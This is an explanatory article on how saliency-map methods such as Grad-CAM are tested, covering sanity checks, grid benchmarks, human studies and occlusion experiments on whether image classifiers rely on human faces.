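If a map stays the same after the network's learned weights are destroyed, it cannot explain what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

For the first test, the researchers took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the class scores down towards the input and making new maps at each stage. For the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, which left them able only to guess on new images.

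Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, and the maps broke up into more scattered regions when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. A Guided Grad-CAM picture for "nurse" could therefore show much the same sharply drawn eyes even if the network had learned nothing about nurses.

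Adebayo and colleagues did not test VGG16, and whether Grad-CAM passes their test depends partly on how one measures change. One of their measures, SSIM (structural similarity), compares two pictures patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps were among the most similar before and after randomisation, close to those of the two methods that failed. Coarse, smooth maps may simply tend to resemble one another.

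Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. The Grad-CAM maps of the VGG16 with a blind area also depended on its weights, but they highlighted parts of the image that could not affect any class score.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method that works can also fail the test, because the outcome depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps.

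They therefore designed tasks in which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. After training on this task, a ResNet-18 produced maps that highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network produced maps that highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both gave this result, so guided backpropagation passed this test after failing the original one. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, but they concluded that this kind of test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

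Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with SSIM itself. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. Two unrelated maps of random noise have a covariance of zero, which reduces the factor to C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C). This is close to zero if the noise is strong. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore pass with an excellent score, although its maps explain nothing.

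Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. They randomised a VGG16 above layer 12 and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Facial features, a hat and the outline of a fish still stood out, while a lake's surface and grass were still marked as unimportant. The lower layers had not changed, so they still responded strongly to the same parts of the picture.

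Randomising only VGG16's fully connected layers changes Grad-CAM's 512 channel weights but leaves the conv5_3 activations unchanged. Cells where no channel is active stay blank, and the hottest cells tend to be those with the strongest activations, whatever the class. If many channels respond strongly to a face, the face could stay highlighted even though the network can no longer identify nurses.

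The randomisation and occlusion tests can disagree. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation did poorly under randomisation but clearly better than plain gradients under occlusion. Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement but a poor basis for ranking methods. A developer can also deliberately train a model to produce misleading maps, and the test doesn't protect against this.

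### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built test images for which they knew part of the answer in advance. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. They then made a map for the class of one photograph and measured how much of it fell in the right quarter:

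L = sum of positive values in the right quarter / sum of positive values in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a map with the same value everywhere scores 0.25. Each version of the test used 2,000 maps per method.

In the ordinary version, the network processes the whole grid and gives one score per class. Grad-CAM did well on this test with VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and with ResNet-18, provided the maps came from the last convolutional layer. But colour in the wrong quarter isn't always a mistake in this version. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed, and a faithful map should highlight those features.

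Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a stricter version by running the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and giving each quarter its own classifier, so that only one quarter could affect a given class score. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. Grad-CAM did worse than on the ordinary grids because its maps highlighted both corners, although only the top left one affected the score.

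Grad-CAM makes these errors because it averages gradients. The same fault appeared in the masked VGG16, and the grids reproduce it in other networks. LayerCAM avoided the errors because it does not average. HiResCAM's calculation, which multiplies each activation in the last convolutional layer by its own gradient, also avoided them. On the ordinary grids, this calculation located the correct quarter about as well as Grad-CAM did, so averaging brought no clear benefit there.

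The grids also show how much comparisons between methods depend on the choice of layer. Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied several gradient methods at that same layer, most of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation disappeared.

Smoothing had a similar effect. Maps made with integrated gradients start from the pixels and are normally noisy, but with enough blurring they located the correct quarter better than Grad-CAM on VGG11. The blurred maps also tended to do well and badly on the same images as Grad-CAM, with the correlation between the two methods' scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80.

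The 2023 follow-up extended the tests to seven networks, including VGG19 and GoogLeNet. Grad-CAM located the correct quarter poorly at every depth except near the last convolutional layer. These results are much stronger evidence for using that layer than the few "tiger cat" maps in the original Grad-CAM paper.

But the grids can only test whether the colour is in the right photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the grids cannot be used to evaluate where it falls within that photograph. If one quarter shows a nurse, a heatmap that highlights her face and one that highlights her uniform get the same score.

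### Recognising the class and the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could learn anything from the maps, but they used Guided Grad-CAM in these studies, not plain Grad-CAM.

One study showed 43 online workers maps for 90 combinations of image and class, and asked them to name the class each map was for. Each photograph contained two classes of object, such as a person and a horse, so guessing would be right about half the time. With Guided Grad-CAM, people named the correct class 61.23 percent of the time.

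The workers who compared maps from VGG16 and AlexNet correctly rated VGG16 as more reliable. On the PASCAL benchmark's accuracy measure, after further training on its photographs, VGG16 scored 79.09 and AlexNet scored 69.20.

This result is the best evidence in the original paper that the maps help people judge a network, but it involves only one pair of networks. The two networks also have different architectures, which can make their maps look different regardless of what the networks have learned. Guided Grad-CAM pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so the workers may have preferred the look of VGG16's maps for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

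*HIVE* (2021) reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants on four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. The explanations made people trust the network's predictions even when these were wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### Catching a network's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured whether heatmaps help people catch a network's mistakes. They showed 320 people photographs, each with the label and confidence score a ResNet-34 had given it, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw one kind of explanation.

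A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool the network. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
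| Three similar training photographs of the predicted class | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to how well people performed. A map that contained no information about the classifier was about as useful, so any benefit from heatmaps may have come from pointing out the main object. Showing people similar training photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but made them worse at judging dog breeds.

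Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected labels by the confidence score alone was right for 80.79 percent of photographs. People who saw only the score were right for 84.79 percent, and those who also saw heatmaps were right for up to 88.77 percent. But the map made without the classifier also gave an improvement in this range. With dog breeds, people did worse than the automatic rule with or without a heatmap.

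The study also casts doubt on localisation scores as a measure of usefulness. Neither a map's pointing-game score nor how well its box matched the annotators' box was a good predictor of how accurately people judged the label.

### Predicting what a network will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new photograph. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants. Participants studied examples, each showing a photograph, the network's output and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the network's output for new photographs without heatmaps. One control group studied maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph and contained no information about the network.

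In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this. In the second, a network classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions, in percent.

| Task | No heatmaps | Uninformative maps | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM relative to no heatmaps |
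|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet mistakes | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 0.90 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM was the most useful of the six methods tested, and the uninformative maps did not help. The improvement of about 21 points is the strongest evidence that Grad-CAM can help people discover a bias. But on the ImageNet mistakes, Grad-CAM was the least useful of the six, and people did better without it. Colin and colleagues found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

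The tasks differ in where the evidence is. Snow lies outside the animal, so even a coarse map can show that the network is using the background. Two similar ImageNet classes may differ only in a detail within the object, and a map that highlights the whole object does not single out that detail. This difference between the tasks may explain the results, but Colin and colleagues did not vary the location of the evidence separately from the task.

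If the explanation is right, Grad-CAM should be better at distinguishing a network that uses faces from one that uses uniforms than at showing which parts of the face a network uses. A face and a uniform usually occupy different cells, but a hairline and eyebrows may share one. The participants also learned from a series of examples that included the network's outputs, so the result supports looking for a pattern across many photographs more than drawing conclusions from a single map.

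## How to test whether a classifier relies on the face

When a heatmap highlights a nurse's face, the direct way to test whether the "nurse" score depends on that face is to change the face, leave the rest of the photograph alone and run the network again. The edit itself can change the score, even if the classifier doesn't rely on the face, so the test needs controls and more than one photograph.

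### Covering the face

The simplest change is to fill a box around the face with grey and record how far the class score falls. Some of the fall may come from having a grey box in the picture at all, so the next step is to cover an equal area of plain background. With S for the class score,

effect of the face = (fall in S with the face covered) − (average fall in S with an equal area of background covered)

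The table gives invented scores for one photograph.

| Version of the photograph | "Nurse" score | "Doctor" score | "Nurse" minus "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Face covered | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Equal area of background covered | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Equal area of the uniform covered | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Covering the face lowers the "nurse" score by 1.5, but covering the background lowers it by 0.5, so the face itself accounts for about 1.0. The last column better shows what decides between the two classes. The lead of "nurse" over "doctor" shrinks by 1.2 when the face is covered, 0.1 when the background is, and 2.0 when part of the uniform is. This network uses the face but depends more on the uniform, and that would be true even if its Grad-CAM map highlighted only the face.

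*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the covered patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures the score for the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice matters when the network classifies a male nurse as a doctor. Covering his face might lower the "doctor" score and raise the "nurse" score, so a tester who records only one score will miss part of the effect.

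A classifier may rely on the face even if covering it has little effect. In the earlier example where either a face or a uniform was enough, covering only the face would change nothing. The test should also include images with both the face and the clothes covered. If the score then falls by much more than the sum of the falls from covering each one alone, each cue can replace the other.

### Why a grey box disturbs the network

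If a grey box covers the face, VGG16's filters respond to the box's edges and corners as they would to any others. This happens even when the box matches the average colour of the training images. Programs usually subtract that colour before a photograph enters VGG16, which turns the box into a block of zeros, but a convolutional network cannot skip part of an image.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out more and more 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. Its predictions drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and were largely unrelated to the original class once a quarter of the picture was black.

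A single box over a face looks less like a crossword puzzle than scattered patches do, so the masking itself should distort the prediction less. The size of the face also matters, because a face 30 pixels wide covers about 2 percent of a 224 × 224 image, while one 112 pixels wide covers a quarter.

Covering part of a photograph can also push the classifier towards one of the classes under study. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. If grey boxes push a classifier towards "doctor" wherever they are, covering a nurse's face will make the classifier seem to rely on the face. One can check for this by covering random areas in many photographs and comparing how often the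 network predicts each class before and after.

Training the network on partly covered images makes it much less sensitive to the patches, as Jain and colleagues found, but it also produces a different network from the one under investigation. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its class scores z with a linear formula:

corrected scores = W · z + b

They choose W and b so that predictions for covered inputs match those for the originals. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. In their medical tests, this reduced the bias about as well as remedies that need more computation, and sometimes better, though the image network was not a VGG16. In a test of faces, the correction should be fitted on images covered by randomly placed boxes. If it were fitted on photographs with covered faces, it would restore the original predictions and hide the effect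 being tested.

### What blurring and inpainting change

Blurring a face avoids the sharp edges of a solid patch but removes less information. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reports that networks could identify blurred faces from among 40 people with over 50 percent accuracy, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Those networks had trained on blurred faces, so the result shows that identity information survives blurring but doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. If blurring a face leaves the "nurse" score unchanged, the network may still be responding to a skin-coloured oval above a collar.

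Inpainting fills a removed region with plausible content from a generative model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses it in the occlusion test in place of the usual grey patch. However, the most plausible content between hair and shoulders may well be another face, in which case the test measures the effect of changing the face rather than removing it.

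*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, considers blurring and inpainting good candidates for erasing information, but warns that the choice of inpainter or blurring method can raise new problems. Using several fills is therefore safer. If grey, blurring and inpainting all lower the score more when applied to the face than to the background, the fill is unlikely to be the cause of the difference.

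### Swapping the face

The tester has to put a different face into the same photograph to find out whether the network responds to any face or only to certain features, such as those more common in women. Covering the face cannot show this.

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested whether the apparent gender of a face affects the labels that four commercial image classifiers give a photograph. They used software to vary each face from masculine to feminine in seven steps. The software changed only the facial skin, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same, as did features such as smiling and apparent age. For each label, they counted the photographs that received it at each step, divided each count by the count at the neutral middle step, and fitted a straight line to the results. A slope of zero means that the apparent gender of the face has no effect on the label.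 For many occupations, including nurses and scientists, the slopes followed the actual gender gap in the job.

All seven versions pass through the same software, so any traces it leaves are unlikely to explain the slope, although the most extreme faces fall outside the range of its training data.

Keeping the hair fixed isolates the face, but it means a flat slope can't rule out gender detection. A doctor-or-nurse network could be unaffected by the face swap and still detect gender from the hair, as the ImageNet-trained networks of Crawford and colleagues tended to do. Swapping hairstyles separately would reveal this. If covering the face lowers the "nurse" score but swapping it makes no difference, the network probably responds to the presence of a face, regardless of whose it is.

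### From one photograph to many

The photographs should include men and women in both occupations and some cases the network gets wrong. The tester should choose them before seeing their heatmaps. Over n photographs, the average effect has a margin of error of about 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual effects. With an average fall of 0.8, a standard deviation of 1.5 and 200 photographs, the margin is about 0.2, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

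We can use the same photographs to test whether the heatmaps were informative, by comparing those whose Grad-CAM map highlights the face with the rest. If covering the face lowers the score equally in both groups, the network relies on faces, but we can't use the map to tell when. If covering a highlighted face has little effect, a HiResCAM map can help show whether Grad-CAM highlighted the face because it averages the gradients.

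The test can also show how well a remedy works. Selvaraju and colleagues balanced the training photographs of their doctor-or-nurse network. Measuring the effect of covering the face on both the original and the retrained network would show how much the balancing reduced reliance on faces.

### Every human face in ImageNet

In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) covered or blurred the human faces in the ImageNet challenge photographs to protect people's privacy. The experiment is also the largest test of how much object classifiers rely on faces.

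"A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet" used software to detect faces in all 1,431,093 photographs of the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, and had online workers correct the boxes drawn around them. It found 562,626 faces in 243,198 photographs, 17 percent of the total, although only three of the classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). In 106 classes, more than half of the photographs contain a face. Faces appear in 59 percent of photographs of clothing and 48 percent of those of musical instruments, but in fewer than 2 percent of those of birds.

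The researchers tested ordinary networks on altered photographs and also trained new networks on them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct class was among a network's top five predictions.

| Network | Ordinary training: original photographs | Ordinary training: blurred faces | Ordinary training: grey boxes | New training: original photographs | New training: blurred faces | New training: grey boxes |
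|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.1 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| VGG16 | 90.4 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 91.7 |

(In the last three columns, each network trained on the same kind of photographs as those used to test it.)

Hiding human faces hardly affected overall accuracy, and the ordinary VGG16 lost about as much accuracy as the other networks. VGG16's top prediction was correct for 71.7 percent of photographs after training on the originals, 70.8 percent after training on versions with blurred faces, and 70.6 percent after training on versions with grey boxes over the faces.

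These averages understate the effect on photographs with faces, because most photographs did not change. If faces are as common in the test photographs as in the whole collection, the ordinary VGG16's loss of 0.7 points with blurring corresponds to about 4 points among photographs with faces (0.7 / 0.17), and its loss with grey boxes corresponds to about 6.5 points. Some of the loss with grey boxes comes from the boxes themselves, since blue boxes hid the same pixels but lowered accuracy further, to 88.9 percent.

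The new networks were trained on photographs with blurred or boxed-out faces, so these alterations were not new at test time, but the networks could also learn to use other evidence in place of faces. Their results show that a network can classify ImageNet photographs almost as well without human faces, but not how much the original VGG16 used faces.

Top-five accuracy fell most for classes whose objects overlap with faces. Averaged over the networks trained on blurred photographs, it fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica", 8.7 for "mask" and 6.0 for "snorkel". Blurring a player's face also blurs part of the harmonica, so the drop does not show that the networks had recognised harmonicas by the players' faces. Covering only the eyes and forehead would separate the two explanations, because it would leave the harmonica visible.

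Accuracy on some classes changed after retraining for a reason unrelated to faces. Top-one accuracy fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 points for "Siberian husky", although most photographs of either contain no human face. The two classes look almost the same, and the retrained networks predicted "Siberian husky" more often. Top-five accuracy barely changed for either class. A change in one class's accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on faces to recognise that class.

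Yang and colleagues' results suggest that human faces are supporting evidence in ordinary ImageNet classification and that VGG16 can usually do without them. But accuracy changes only when the ranking of the classes changes, so the class scores may have fallen more than the table suggests. The researchers also left animal faces visible, so the results do not show how much VGG16 relies on a dog's face to recognise its breed. They also do not cover networks retrained for classes such as "nurse", which may depend on faces much more.

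### When the face is the right evidence

Relying on a person's appearance can be a fault in a nurse classifier and a requirement in another network. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, studied networks that write captions for photographs. These networks sometimes chose "man" or "woman" from the surroundings, such as a laptop or a snowboard, when the evidence should have come from the person. (The labels reflected how annotators had described people's outward appearance, not how those people identified.)

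The researchers trained a network called Equalizer with two extra loss terms. One penalises any preference between "man" and "woman" when a mask covers the person, and the other rewards a confident choice when the person is visible. On 500 photographs of men and 500 of women, Equalizer used the wrong gender word for 8.1 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for an ordinary network.

They then used Grad-CAM and an occlusion test to check what the networks had relied on, counting how often the hottest point lay on a person. The table gives their results for the word "man" as percentages.

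| | Grad-CAM | Occlusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Equalizer | 45.2 | 51.1 |

Two methods with different weaknesses agree, which makes it more credible that Equalizer relied more on the person. Still, more than half of its Grad-CAM maps peaked outside the person. A peak inside the person's outline also does not show that the network used the face, because the outlines enclosed the whole body. Burns and colleagues note that their network can use clothing such as dresses, which may be inappropriate for some purposes. Someone has to decide which evidence a network may use before a map can count for or against the network.

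When the researchers covered the people in the test photographs, Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". The surroundings or the surplus of men in the training data could explain this. The shape of the masks may also have mattered, because they followed each person's outline, which can reveal long hair or a skirt. For the same reason, a plain rectangle is better for covering a face than a mask that traces the jaw and hairline.

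### Networks that see only a face

Some networks receive only a cropped face, which they use to identify the person, classify the emotion or detect a forgery. A heatmap that highlights the face as a whole doesn't help there, because it doesn't show which part of the face mattered.

*Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, by John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, includes an example of a face with smiling lips and crying eyes. Grad-CAM failed to highlight the relevant part for each emotion, while the occlusion test gave a better explanation. In other examples, using three networks trained on different face tasks, Grad-CAM highlighted roughly the centre of the face each time, although the faces differed in identity, expression and pose. These few examples are not enough to establish how often this happens, but there are good reasons to expect it.

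One reason is that Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions. According to *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), face-recognition networks typically flatten the last grid of activations into one long list, as VGG16 does, and this keeps positions separate. A channel can then matter around the eyes but not around the mouth, while Grad-CAM gives it the same weight in both places.

Zhang and Günther found that some cells in a network's 7 × 7 activation grid depend on distant parts of the image. They altered a photograph step by step to suppress the activations in one cell, then mapped which pixels had changed. In face-recognition networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. In a shallower network, they depended mostly on the part of the image at their own position. VGG16 is shallower still, so its heatmaps may be displaced less, but a highlighted forehead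 could still partly reflect the eyes.

The occlusion test suits faces because they share a layout, so a tester can cover the left eye in every photograph and average the results. John and colleagues describe a method that projects occlusion maps onto one standard face to produce a single map for the whole network.

Covering parts of an image can also test the maps. Crawford and colleagues hid the pixels that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked highest. The more they hid, the closer their VGG16 networks' accuracy fell to chance. In three of four kinds of network, masks from a network pre-trained on different photographs reduced accuracy less. This control suggests that the maps reflected what each network had learned as well as which parts of a face are generally informative.

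Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues, in *Faces in Focus*, tested whether heatmaps mark what matters across many photographs of the same person. They averaged each person's heatmaps, blacked out the top-ranked pixels in all of that person's photographs, and checked whether the network could still match the photographs. The table shows matching accuracy in percent for two of their seven networks, with 1 percent of the pixels hidden. S-RISE ranks pixels by hiding random parts of the image many times, without using gradients.

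| Method that chose the pixels | FaceNet, trained on real faces | IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| None hidden | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| LayerCAM | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.6 | 94.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.9 | 95.1 |
| S-RISE | 90.3 | 88.0 |

Blacking out the 1 percent of pixels that Grad-CAM selected hurt FaceNet's performance. Blacking out the same number selected by LayerCAM had no effect, so the harm did not come simply from losing 1 percent of the image. For IResNet50, hiding the pixels selected by S-RISE had a larger effect than hiding those selected by Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's small effect was at least partly due to its map missing more important pixels. A method that works on one face network therefore may not work on another.

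The result of a masking test can depend on what replaces the highlighted pixels. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues replaced the pixels highlighted by Grad-CAM++ with black, white, random or average-coloured ones, accuracy averaged over the networks was about 77 percent in each case. When they blurred the pixels instead, it was 96.6 percent. Someone who had tried only blurring would have concluded that the highlighted pixels did not matter.

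*Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), which examines Grad-CAM in deepfake detectors, describes a standard measure that removes important regions step by step and records how far the network's confidence drops. The fill that replaces those regions is even more of a problem in forgery detection, because the detector is meant to respond to traces of editing, and a grey box, a blurred mouth or an inpainted eye is itself an edit. Making the same change to genuine photographs would show how strongly the detector reacts to the edit alone.
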